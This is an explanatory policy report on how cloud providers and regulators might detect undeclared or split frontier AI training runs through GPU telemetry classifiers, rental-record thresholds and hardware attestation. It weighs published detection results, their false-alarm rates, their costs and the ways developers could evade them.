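Suppose a customer reserves 38,000 H100s on one network for 90 days and says it will use them to answer users' questions. If the chips are equally busy day and night, exchange large bursts of data every few seconds and send almost nothing to the internet, the provider has good reason to doubt the customer's declaration. There could still be an innocent explanation, because a company that uses a model to summarise millions of stored documents also has a steady load and few outside requests, although its chips would not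 need to combine corrections to the model as they would in training.

The hardware list lets a provider rule out nearly all of its customers using only rental records, though a customer could try to stay off the list by splitting its run across several accounts. Customers that declare a training run don't need to be detected, so the classifier only has to check those that say they are doing something else.

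The process needs regular maintenance, though. The provider would have to revise its list as it bought faster chips. Heim and colleagues also expect the traces of training to change as developers adopt new model designs and algorithms. A classifier that worked well on last year's models could fail to detect the training of this year's, or mistake a new form of inference for training.

### What the 95% figure measured

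Much of the early optimism about workload classification came from a dataset recorded at MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presented readings from 3,430 jobs on a cluster of 448 NVIDIA V100s, an older data-centre GPU. The researchers had run the jobs themselves, so they knew what each one was. The challenge was to identify a job from one minute of data on seven GPU measures, including power, temperature and memory use.

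Tang and colleagues' best classifier was right 93% of the time on a minute from the middle of a job, but none did better than 83% on the first minute. They suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading data. *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022) raised the accuracy to just over 95% by summarising the readings over each job's whole length.

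This figure measures how well the classifiers identified which of 26 kinds of neural network was being trained. Every labelled job in the dataset was a training job, so the experiment could not show how well a classifier separates training from other work, such as inference or scientific simulation. Later authors have nonetheless cited the figure as evidence that a provider can detect AI training. Ansari, for example, describes it as the accuracy of "identifying AI training across ten different model architectures".

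Heim and colleagues gave three other reasons why the result might not carry over to a commercial provider. The researchers had generated most of the workloads themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They had used few hardware configurations. And an error rate of 5% might be too high if an error meant wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator.

Weiss and colleagues may also have made the test easier by splitting their training and test data by recording rather than by job. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings, and the classifier could have been trained on a recording from one GPU and tested on a nearly identical one from another GPU in the same job. The result is still mildly encouraging, since telling two image-recognition networks apart seems harder than telling training from inference, but it is more useful as history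 than as evidence for a working detector.

### A detector built to face disguises

In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested how well such classifiers withstand deliberate evasion. Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. They took nine readings from each GPU once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data moving in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Every recent NVIDIA GPU provides these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the workload.

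The study covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of them disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle machines.

The detector divides the readings into 30-second samples and calculates 166 features of each, such as the average power, how much the power varies and whether it rises and falls at regular intervals. It then uses a random forest, a collection of 400 decision trees that each vote on whether the sample came from training. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the samples from each run together and tested the detector on runs it had not learned from, which avoids the weakness in the MIT test.

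The detector classified 98.2% of samples correctly. It recognised 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. When the samples were shortened to five seconds of readings, its accuracy was still 98.15%. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy stayed above 99%.

Rahman and Tajdari report perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on undisguised workloads, yet the detector flagged 3.06% of samples from inference and non-AI runs, all of which were undisguised. Including disguised training runs in the detector's training data may have made it more likely to flag honest inference. If so, a provider would have to accept more false alarms to catch more disguised training.

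They also argue that energy will be the hardest thing for an evader to hide, because training on a token takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. The difference is real, but it is of limited help to a provider, which cannot see how many tokens a customer processes. A chip running inference on three times as many tokens could use as much energy as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari recommend a two-stage version of the detector for deployment. Its stage for separating training from inference ignores absolute power levels and relies on patterns over time.

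### Five rounds of attack and defence

Rahman and Tajdari developed both the disguises and the detector. In each round, they invented new disguises aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, measured how often it still recognised training, and then retrained it with the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise.

The retrained detector recognised every disguise it was trained on. The researchers also retrained it without one family of disguises and tested it on that family, to estimate how well it would handle an unfamiliar disguise.

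| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected by the earlier detector | Detected after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading the disguise over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
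| 5 | Designing the disguise with knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

A provider facing a new variation on a known trick could expect results like those in the last column, where the average across all families was 92%. If the trick were of a new kind, results would be closer to those in the column before it, at least until somebody noticed the trick and retrained the detector.

In the fifth round, the evader could inspect the detector from the fourth and design workloads around its weaknesses. Some of these escaped detection 94% of the time. Retraining on other disguises from the round helped, but the detector still recognised only 43% of one unfamiliar family and 87% of the other. Rahman and Tajdari call this level of access a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's detector. It may be less far-fetched than that comparison suggests, because many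 people would handle a detector that many providers share, and an evader could learn something about it by watching which workloads lead to questions.

The family with the 43% rate is less relevant to large training runs. It used LoRA, which adapts an existing model by training a small number of extra weights, and mixed this with a lot of other work. Nobody would train a frontier model from scratch this way. The family with the 87% rate is more relevant because it updated all of a model's weights.

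The most encouraging result is for jobs on several GPUs, where the detector recognised at least 99.6% of the examples of each unfamiliar disguise. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the communication between chips, which an evader also has to disguise. None of the nine readings directly measures traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a node, so the detector must have picked up the traffic's effects on readings such as power and utilisation.

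### What a disguise costs the customer

Heim and colleagues judged that a customer would lose substantial efficiency by altering its power draw, core activity or memory traffic, and a moderate amount by altering its number formats. These were expert judgements, not measurements. Rahman and Tajdari call evasion uneconomic at frontier scale, but they did not measure how much their disguises slowed training, and they leave estimating the overhead for a well-informed evader to future work.

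One way to disguise a training run is to pad it with idle time, which made up as much as 95% of the total in the researchers' tests. A customer that trained for only 5% of the time would need 20 times as many chip-hours. A run that would normally need 38,000 H100s to finish in 90 days would need 760,000, about the capacity of Meta's whole Prometheus site. If the undisguised run cost $100 million, the disguised one would cost $2 billion.

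Mixing training with inference could be much cheaper for some customers. The most diluted version that Rahman and Tajdari tested had 20 times as much inference as training. A customer with no users would get nothing from nearly all the inference it paid for. A large AI company already runs inference for millions of people, so its main burden would be the delay and inconvenience of fitting training around it. Only a few companies have enough chips to hide a frontier run this way, and the tests suggest that it would not work very well. On several GPUs, the detector recognised this kind of disguise at least 99.6% of the time, even when it had not been trained on examples of it.

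Disguises can also leave traces outside the GPU. On a desktop computer, several of them made the CPU work much harder, so the machine excluding the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during undisguised work. A power meter at the wall detected this increase, which did not appear in the GPU readings.

### Eight chips and honest readings

All of this evidence comes from single machines with no more than eight GPUs. A frontier run would use thousands of such machines connected by a network, which the tests did not include. The test runs were also short. Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 65 hours of activity across 1,404 runs, an average of less than three minutes each. A frontier run lasts for weeks and includes hardware failures, restarts and pauses to save checkpoints.

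Detection could well be easier at greater scale. A provider could combine the detector with traffic analysis like Huawei Cloud's, so an evader would have to disguise both the chips' activity and the traffic between them.

The tests also left out one of the most important honest workloads, a service that answers many users at once. Any large customer that declares inference is likely to be running one, so the false-alarm rate for the customers that matter most could be higher or lower than 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, not Amazon's Trainium chips or the TPUs on which Google trains its models. Their evaders worked with PyTorch, a standard software toolkit for AI, and did not write the low-level programs that give an expert finer control over a chip.

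A more serious assumption is that the readings are genuine. In the tests, a tenant could change its own software but not the operating system that reported the readings. This is true of some virtual machines and managed services, but not of the bare-metal clusters that frontier developers prefer, where a customer could falsify the readings without having to disguise the training run. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Kimpson and colleagues add that the tamper-resistant hardware and software needed to prevent this do not yet exist.

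Readings from the management controller and the network switches are harder to falsify. But the detector that reached 98.2% accuracy had all nine GPU readings, and one with fewer might do worse.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry* explores another approach for cases where neither the GPU nor its host computer can be trusted. An inspector sends the chip a series of timed calculations, and slow answers suggest that it is busy with something else. This could expose a supposedly idle chip that was secretly working, but it would not show whether the work was training. The calculations also use power and computing time.

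### Why most alarms could be false

A false-alarm rate of 3.06% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare undeclared training is. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 samples from customers that say they are not training, and 10 of the samples really come from training. At the rates Rahman and Tajdari measured:

true alarms = 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

false alarms = 990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30

Only a quarter of the alarms would be correct. In the tests, 97% were correct, because more than half of the samples came from training. The detector's error rates would be no higher in the provider's data centre, but more of its alarms would be false because it would be checking far more non-training workloads.

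A provider could not practically act on every sample that raises an alarm. A legitimate job that runs for 90 days produces 259,200 samples of 30 seconds each, and a 3.06% false-alarm rate would flag about 7,900 of them. The provider therefore has to combine the samples into one verdict on the job.

In the best case, the errors are random and independent. In an hour of 120 samples, an honest customer's job would then trigger about four alarms and a training job about 119. Flagging only jobs with at least 20 alarms in an hour would almost never flag an honest customer, and would still catch a customer that trained only a third of the time, whose job would trigger about 42. Flagging jobs after their first alarm would wrongly flag 98% of honest customers within the hour.

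But the errors are probably not independent. An average rate of 3% could mean that every honest job occasionally looks like training, or that 3% of honest jobs look like training all the time, perhaps because they process long prompts in a steady stream. In the second case, collecting more samples would only reinforce the same mistake, and a provider that checked 990 honest jobs would still wrongly flag about 30.

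Longer samples were only slightly more accurate, which suggests that at least some of the errors are persistent. If the errors were mostly random noise, a two-minute sample should be far more accurate than a five-second one, because it contains 24 times as many readings. Accuracy was 98.15% at five seconds and between 98.2% and 99.0% for samples of 15 seconds to two minutes. A provider should therefore ask for false-alarm rates per job before relying on a detector, because the published rates are per sample.

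Adjusting the detector's alarm threshold can help. The detector estimates the probability that a sample comes from training, and the provider chooses how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect an inspector looking for secret training to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms. They expect a commercial provider to choose a higher one to avoid bothering its customers. A provider that chose its own threshold would therefore have a reason to set it too high, and a regulator would need to watch for this.

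Screening by hardware probably helps more, because it leaves fewer truthfully declared jobs to check. If 30 of a provider's very large customers declared something other than training, and the detector persistently misjudged 3% of truthfully declared jobs, the provider could expect about one false alarm, which it could resolve by talking to the customer. The same detector would wrongly flag about 3,000 out of 100,000 small customers.

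### What monitoring costs to run

Collecting routine readings is cheap. Nine readings a second from each of 38,000 chips come to about 30 billion a day, or about 120 gigabytes at four bytes each, which would fit on a laptop. The provider could also check only a sample of nodes. Developing the detector would cost more, because the provider has to record known workloads on every hardware configuration and repeat the work when the hardware changes. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings took only about 117 GPU-hours, but recordings from clusters of thousands of chips would be far more expensive.

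More detailed readings could in principle make a detector more accurate, but collecting them can slow the customer's work enormously. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses such readings to check whether a model performing inference is as large or as small as its operator claims, but does not try to detect training. The accompanying code, sept-usc's *Wave*, relies on an NVIDIA profiling tool called Nsight Compute.

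Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown from this kind of profiling at 1,200% to 5,300%. A job would take 13 to 54 times as long, which rules out continuous use on any commercial cluster. NVIDIA designed the tool to help programmers find faults in their code, not to run continuously.

Occasional spot checks would cost less. If a provider profiled one second every hour, the worst slowdown would add 53 seconds to each hour, or about 1.5%. In a training run the other chips would wait for the slowest, so the whole cluster would lose that time even if the provider profiled only one node. On a $100 million run, that would cost about $1.5 million. An honest customer would probably object, and a dishonest one might notice the slowdown and behave differently until it ended.

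For routine monitoring, investigating alarms is likely to cost more than collecting the readings. Staff have to compare the customer's records with network traffic and ask the customer for an explanation. If each alarm took 20 hours of staff time, the 40 alarms in the earlier example would take 800 hours, including 600 spent on false alarms. At the $157 an hour that the Commerce Department assumed for lawyers, the 800 hours would cost about $126,000.

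That is a small sum for a large provider, but honest customers might have to reveal which models they run, how many users they have or how they organise their work to clear themselves of suspicion. Heim and colleagues propose that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. An alarm that is wrong three times out of four hardly meets that standard by itself.

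## Can a provider notice a run split across accounts or companies?

A provider can catch a customer that splits a training run across several accounts if it can tell that the accounts are linked. A run split across several providers is harder to catch because each provider sees only its own piece. The main proposal for detecting both relies largely on each piece being conspicuous on its own. The proposal is sensible, but it rests on reasoning and has not been tested in the field.

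### Three kinds of compute structuring

Compute structuring resembles paying $50,000 into a US bank as six deposits, each below the $10,000 limit above which the bank must report cash.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes three kinds of compute structuring. In sequential structuring, a developer trains a model partway, saves a checkpoint and continues under another account or with another provider. Seferis and Fist consider this the most straightforward and affordable kind, because only the logistics change. In parallel structuring, several clusters train copies of the model at the same time on different data and periodically combine the results. In masking, a developer disguises a workload as something else, such as inference or a weather simulation.

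### Adding the pieces back together

Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms. The first classifies individual workloads. If a customer declares that it is training a model, the provider accepts this. Otherwise the provider works out three numbers and compares each with a threshold: the operations that the rented machines could theoretically perform, the speed (that total divided by the length of the rental), and the bandwidth between nodes. A workload counts as training if it reaches all three thresholds, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and non-training if it reaches none.

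The threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal one, because each piece is smaller than the whole run. For a legal threshold of 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24, which about 130 H100s rented for 90 days would reach at peak speed. They keep the test crude because they would rather inspect some innocent customers than miss a dangerous run.

This approach has an advantage over the telemetry detectors, which a customer can sometimes fool by changing how busy its chips look. Adding fake activity does not reduce the operations, speed or bandwidth that a training run needs, so masking cannot bring a large run below the thresholds. However, the algorithm cannot distinguish a training run from an inference service of the same size.

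The second algorithm looks for workloads that might belong together. It takes all of one customer's current and booked workloads that might be training. For each period, it adds up workloads that follow one another, then workloads that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data, and then both groups together. If any sum exceeds the legal threshold or a speed limit, the provider inspects the customer.

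Suppose a developer needs 38,200 H100s for 90 days to perform 10^26 operations, and splits the run into ten rentals of nine days each. Each rental performs only 10^25 operations, but together they reach the threshold. The speed test is even more useful here, because each rental uses 38,200 chips and so is as fast as the undivided run. A provider could therefore notice any one rental without knowing about the other nine.

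The second algorithm needs repairs before anyone could use it. It leaves out workloads that have finished, so the total would omit the early parts of a sequence. It also examines every subset of a customer's workloads, and 30 workloads have more than a billion subsets. A provider could instead keep a record of finished workloads and add up all of the customer's workloads in each period, which would be simpler and more cautious.

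To catch parallel structuring, the provider has to measure the data passing between clusters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps. If separate clusters had trained copies of the model and exchanged a 32-bit correction for each parameter after every step, each copy would have sent about 2.7 terabytes per step, or 630 petabytes in all. Seferis and Fist would set the data limit a few orders of magnitude below the expected total. A limit of one thousandth of that total would be 630 terabytes.

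### What the speed limit would catch

Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. They do not give a figure, but for 10^26 operations and three years it would be:

10^26 operations ÷ 94.7 million seconds ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

About 1,070 H100s would reach this limit at their peak 16-bit speed. The example uses 38,200, about 36 times as many. To keep every piece of the $100 million run under the limit, the developer would need at least 36 customers that nobody could connect with one another. Each would need a convincing identity and nearly $3 million for its share of the run.

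The limit would also apply to many customers that have nothing to do with frontier training. Renting 1,070 H100s costs about $19 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, which many companies could afford. A customer using newer chips would need fewer of them to exceed the limit. Four of NVIDIA's 72-chip Rubin racks would be enough at their 16-bit speed, and one would be enough at its 8-bit speed.

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, enough for about 14,700 customers with 1,070 each. The real number must be much lower, because a few companies hold far more than that. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had access to 18% of the total. Several hundred to a few thousand seems plausible for 2026, but this is a guess.

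Seferis and Fist assume that unnecessary inspections would not cost too much, because few companies can finance frontier training. The cost depends on how thorough the inspections are. A brief one might take 20 hours of staff time, as the previous section assumed for a telemetry alarm, and cost about $3,100. A thorough one might take 500 hours and cost $78,500. If 1,000 customers exceeded the limit, inspecting each of them once would cost $3.1 million for brief inspections or $78.5 million for thorough ones.

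Regulators would also have to lower the limit over time to keep catching models of the same ability. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better training methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so the limit would have to fall at the same rate. The table shows the maximum number of customers who could exceed each limit with the 2025 stock of chips, and the cost of inspecting them all.

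| Speed limit | H100s needed to reach it | Maximum number of customers | Cost of brief inspections | Cost of thorough inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,070 | 14,700 | $46 million | $1.2 billion |
| After one year | 360 | 44,000 | $140 million | $3.5 billion |
| After two years | 120 | 132,000 | $410 million | $10 billion |

A provider could make fewer inspections by allowing for realistic utilisation. The algorithms count chips' peak performance, but at 34% utilisation, 1,070 H100s would need almost nine years to perform 10^26 operations. With a limit of about 3,100 H100s, a customer at that utilisation would still need at least three years, and at most about 5,000 customers could exceed the limit. But an efficient customer using 8-bit numbers could finish much sooner.

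### Do the five assumptions hold?

Seferis and Fist state the assumptions behind their method:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can record the main measurements of each workload while protecting customers' privacy.
3. Providers can verify their customers' identities.
4. Providers can report large workloads and their owners to each other or to a central body.
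5. Developers want to finish training within a reasonable time, at most about 18 months.

They then work through scenarios and argue that the algorithms would detect each kind of structuring if these assumptions hold. They did not run the algorithms on real or simulated customer records, so there is no measured detection or false-alarm rate.

The first assumption already looks doubtful for runs of 10^26 operations. In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 NVIDIA B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 34% utilisation, 15,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in about 100 days. So a company other than the largest American providers can host a run of this size, and the number of such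 companies will grow as chips get faster.

Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of providers is not important. This is reasonable for sequential structuring, where every piece needs a full-sized cluster. For parallel structuring, any provider that can supply one piece is relevant, and far more companies can rent out 1,000 H100s than 38,200. A reporting scheme limited to the ten largest providers would miss any pieces placed elsewhere.

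The second assumption is fairly safe because the algorithms need only rental records and network measurements, not readings from inside the node. The third holds for honest customers, but one developer could use front companies with genuine documents to pass as several.

The fifth assumption has a good theoretical basis. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a model from Epoch AI in which the longest worthwhile run is:

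maximum duration = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

The hardware rate measures computing power per dollar, and the software rate measures the efficiency of training methods. With recent growth of 1.37-fold, 3-fold and 3.5-fold a year, converted to continuous rates, the longest worthwhile training run is about four and a half months. Under an international agreement that slowed all three, Rahman's figure rises to 740 days. A three-year run would be too long in either case, although a developer that only wanted a dangerous model, and did not care about being ahead, might wait.

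### Who would compare the records?

The fourth assumption is the furthest from being met. US banks report large cash deposits to the Treasury, which can compare reports from different banks. No similar system covers cloud computing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, noted in June that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify who their customers were or share that information with the government.

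In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting machines in other countries, which BIS (2026) calls "remote computing arrangements". The rule took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A deal like Tencent's would probably now need a licence.

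Commerce should learn about some large customers and their providers from licence applications. This makes it a natural candidate to run a register of computing use in the United States, which would fit the government-run scheme that Egan and Heim proposed. But a licensing system for Chinese customers could not serve as that register by itself, because it would not add up the rentals of an American developer, or of a front company that appeared to have its headquarters in an allied country.

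The register could be small enough for an ordinary database to handle easily. If providers reported every workload that could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days, the world's 2025 stock of chips could generate at most about 120,000 entries per quarter. Each entry would need the customer's identifier, the type and number of chips, the start and end dates, and the amount of data exchanged with other sites. Seferis and Fist see the main difficulty as political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a common procedure. They suggest providers might begin sharing information voluntarily.

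Matching the accounts would be harder than storing the entries. Seferis and Fist would protect privacy by replacing customers' legal names with identifiers, but accounts can then be matched only if every provider gives the same customer the same identifier. One solution would be to derive the identifier from the customer's company registration number, using a secret key that the register controls. The register could then match identifiers without publishing customer lists. It would still treat two front companies as unrelated, because each would have its own genuine registration number. To connect them, it would also need to compare their owners and sources of money, which would make the system more intrusive.

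Providers could use network records to link accounts without relying on paperwork. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest that providers might detect parallel structuring from how much data a cluster exchanges and with which internet addresses. If two supposedly unrelated customers exchanged hundreds of terabytes, a provider would have good reason to ask questions. They expect detection to be difficult unless providers share this information, and they consider work on identity checks and workload monitoring too slow to keep up with the risk.

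A register would also miss any piece too small to report. Ansari describes a game-theoretic study by the research institute RAND that uses BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, as an example. Training BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, and according to the study, a developer could theoretically hide the run by splitting it into 58 workloads of 10^22. The calculation doesn't show that anyone could coordinate the pieces efficiently or pass 58 identity checks. BLOOM was also small by today's standards, and a run of 10^26 operations would need 10,000 workloads of 10^22.

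According to Ansari, the RAND study also identifies evidence that does not depend on a workload's size. One example is the share of a program's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, the basic step in AI calculations. This share could help a provider decide which small workloads are worth adding up. But measuring it would require readings from inside the node, and inference uses the same kind of instruction. The study also notes that identity checks need not depend on a compute threshold, because they can look for signs of who the user is and what they intend to do.

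### Training over slow connections

Parallel structuring used to be impractical because copies of a model had to exchange corrections after every training step, which only a data centre's internal network could handle. Low-communication training methods, such as DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, require far fewer exchanges. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their changes, which reduces communication about 500-fold with only a small loss of quality.

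Splitting a run across more sites makes training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a run at a single site to produce an equally good model.

Seferis and Fist were aware of this method but based their argument on experiments from 2023 and 2024, which trained models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight GPUs each. Runs using the technique have since become much larger. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, across several continents, using about 6 × 10^22 operations. Its sites trained independently for 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging data. According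 to Rahman, the largest published run based on DiLoCo as of May 2026 was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10^23 operations.

That is still about a two-hundredth of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimated at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models. Epoch AI concludes that training on this scale over the internet is technically feasible, but the groups attempting it are unlikely to gather enough chips to match the frontier this decade.

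Training over the internet could pass a fixed legal threshold while remaining well behind the leading laboratories, whose own runs keep growing. If runs like Covenant-72B kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach 10^26 operations in less than two years. Growth that fast may well not last, since it depends on finding far more chips, but even slower growth could bring them above the threshold. Epoch AI accepts that such projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on training taking place in large data centres.

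Most of these projects pool computers from many contributors and publicise their work. Kryś and colleagues call this pooling "decentralised training". They use "distributed training" only for a single developer coordinating several sites, which is the more relevant case for a cloud provider. They think low-communication methods make parallel structuring significantly more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. They also stress that these methods do not reduce the total computing a model needs. The developer still has to obtain the chips somewhere, so complete records of who rents them would remain useful.

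The effect on the data limit is more worrying. With exchanges every 500 steps, each copy in the DeepSeek-V3 example would send about 1.3 petabytes instead of 630 petabytes. That is still twice the 630-terabyte limit, but compression could bring it below the limit. The provider could lower the limit, but would then also flag customers who were only moving large datasets. The text used to train DeepSeek-V3 would take up roughly 60 terabytes.

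Seferis and Fist also expect the exchanges to form a recognisable pattern because they happen at regular intervals. Kryś and colleagues think a developer could probably hide this pattern. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if the pieces of a run could train almost independently, for example if a developer trained separate parts of a model and joined them at the end. At the time of their writing, nobody had shown that this works at frontier scale. They suggest that governments monitor the research closely, and say that hardware attestation might become necessary.

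### Honest developers spread their training too

Seferis and Fist propose treating any workload that looks like training and exchanges data with the outside world as suspicious. This rule would have been reasonable when nearly all training took place at one site. But Kryś and colleagues report that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, across more than one data centre, and they expect the practice to spread because few places can supply enough electricity for the largest runs. In *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) recommend that European governments make multi-site training easier, including by clarifying how data protection rules apply to training data that crosses borders within the EU.

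Honest developers could avoid suspicion by declaring which sites are working together. Providers would then add up the declared parts of the run and check them against the traffic. This would take some coordination, but providers would not have to guess whether two clusters were linked. The remaining alarms would come from undeclared links, which would be a much better reason for an inspection.

### What splitting a run costs

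Splitting a run into consecutive parts should add little to the computing bill. The developer has to move a checkpoint and set up each new cluster, and it may need several companies with believable identities. The speed test is valuable mainly because it detects this cheap option without matching accounts.

Parallel structuring costs more. Rahman estimates from a computer simulation that training with 10^25 operations over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as in one place, and that the extra cost rises steeply for larger runs. At 10^26 operations, the simulated hardware would cost $3.8 billion, and the model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently with 2 × 10^25 operations. These figures are uncertain because he extrapolated from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. They are also for a developer that buys its chips and hides them at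 many small sites, so they do not directly measure the cost of splitting a run between cloud companies with faster connections.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests making parallel structuring harder by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their maximum size, asking internet companies to look for suspicious transfers, or giving the task to intelligence agencies. It warns that lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive and that skilled opponents might evade the internet companies. Rahman considers internet monitoring probably ineffective and has more confidence in tracking chips, rewarding whistleblowers, and limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

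A memory limit works because each site normally has to hold all or a large part of the model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, proposes such a limit in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, would have to be registered and monitored. A provider could apply this rule using its inventory, without looking at any workloads.

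The limit equals the memory of only 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The 2025 stock of chips could form nearly a million clusters of that size, whereas 14,700 customers could exceed Seferis and Fist's speed limit. A government might accept that burden as part of an international halt to AI development, but the burden would be much harder to justify for a rule meant to find a few undeclared training runs among ordinary cloud customers.

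## Can hardware prove a compute total to someone who does not trust the provider?

Hardware cannot yet prove how many operations went into a whole training run. Today's AI chips can show an outsider that they are genuine, started with approved software and are keeping a workload private from the machine's operator. Proving a total would also require counters that the operator cannot reset and some assurance that no chips are missing from the sum. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide these, but most of the designs exist only on paper.

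### A signed statement and an audit

In the simplest option, which needs no special hardware, the provider signs a statement that a customer used, for example, 38,200 H100s for 90 days, and an auditor checks it. A digital signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. The signature mainly helps with enforcement, because a regulator can punish a false signed statement more easily than a vague answer.

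An auditor can compare the provider's stated compute total with its bills, electricity use and purchase invoices, and ask the chip maker and electricity company for their own copies. If the records agree, the provider probably owned the chips and rented them out for as long as it claimed, but the auditor could still only estimate the number of operations from the bill.

Ansari describes Miles Brundage and colleagues' four-level scale for AI audits. The top level adds short-notice inspections, hardware attestation, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the highest levels not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

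A provider or developer that lies also needs its staff to keep quiet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively quick to set up, but are unsure how well these would work against a small, loyal team. If AI systems do more of the research, there could also be fewer human witnesses.

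### How hardware attestation works

Attestation replaces the provider's signature with one from the chip. It relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers linked by mathematics. The private key produces signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. On a chip such as the H100, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip and records the matching public key.
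2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) carries an approved signature, and refuses to run anything else. This is called secure boot.
3. An outside checker sends the chip a new random number. The chip returns a signed report containing that number, its identity, and digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report.
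4. The checker verifies the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones.

The process fails if the operator can copy the private key, because the operator could then sign any report. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, therefore prefer a chip that generates its own key, so that no copy exists elsewhere. The checker also has to trust the manufacturer, which normally decides what firmware to approve. This would be a problem for a treaty between the United States and China, and Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector accepted by both countries might approve the firmware instead.

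A valid signature shows only that a report came from a particular chip. If the operator has reset a counter, the chip will sign the wrong number and the signature will still be valid.

### What current chips can attest

Chip makers developed attestation mainly for confidential computing, so that a customer could check a chip's protected area, or TEE, before sending it secrets. Attestation already works for small, well-defined tasks. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology.

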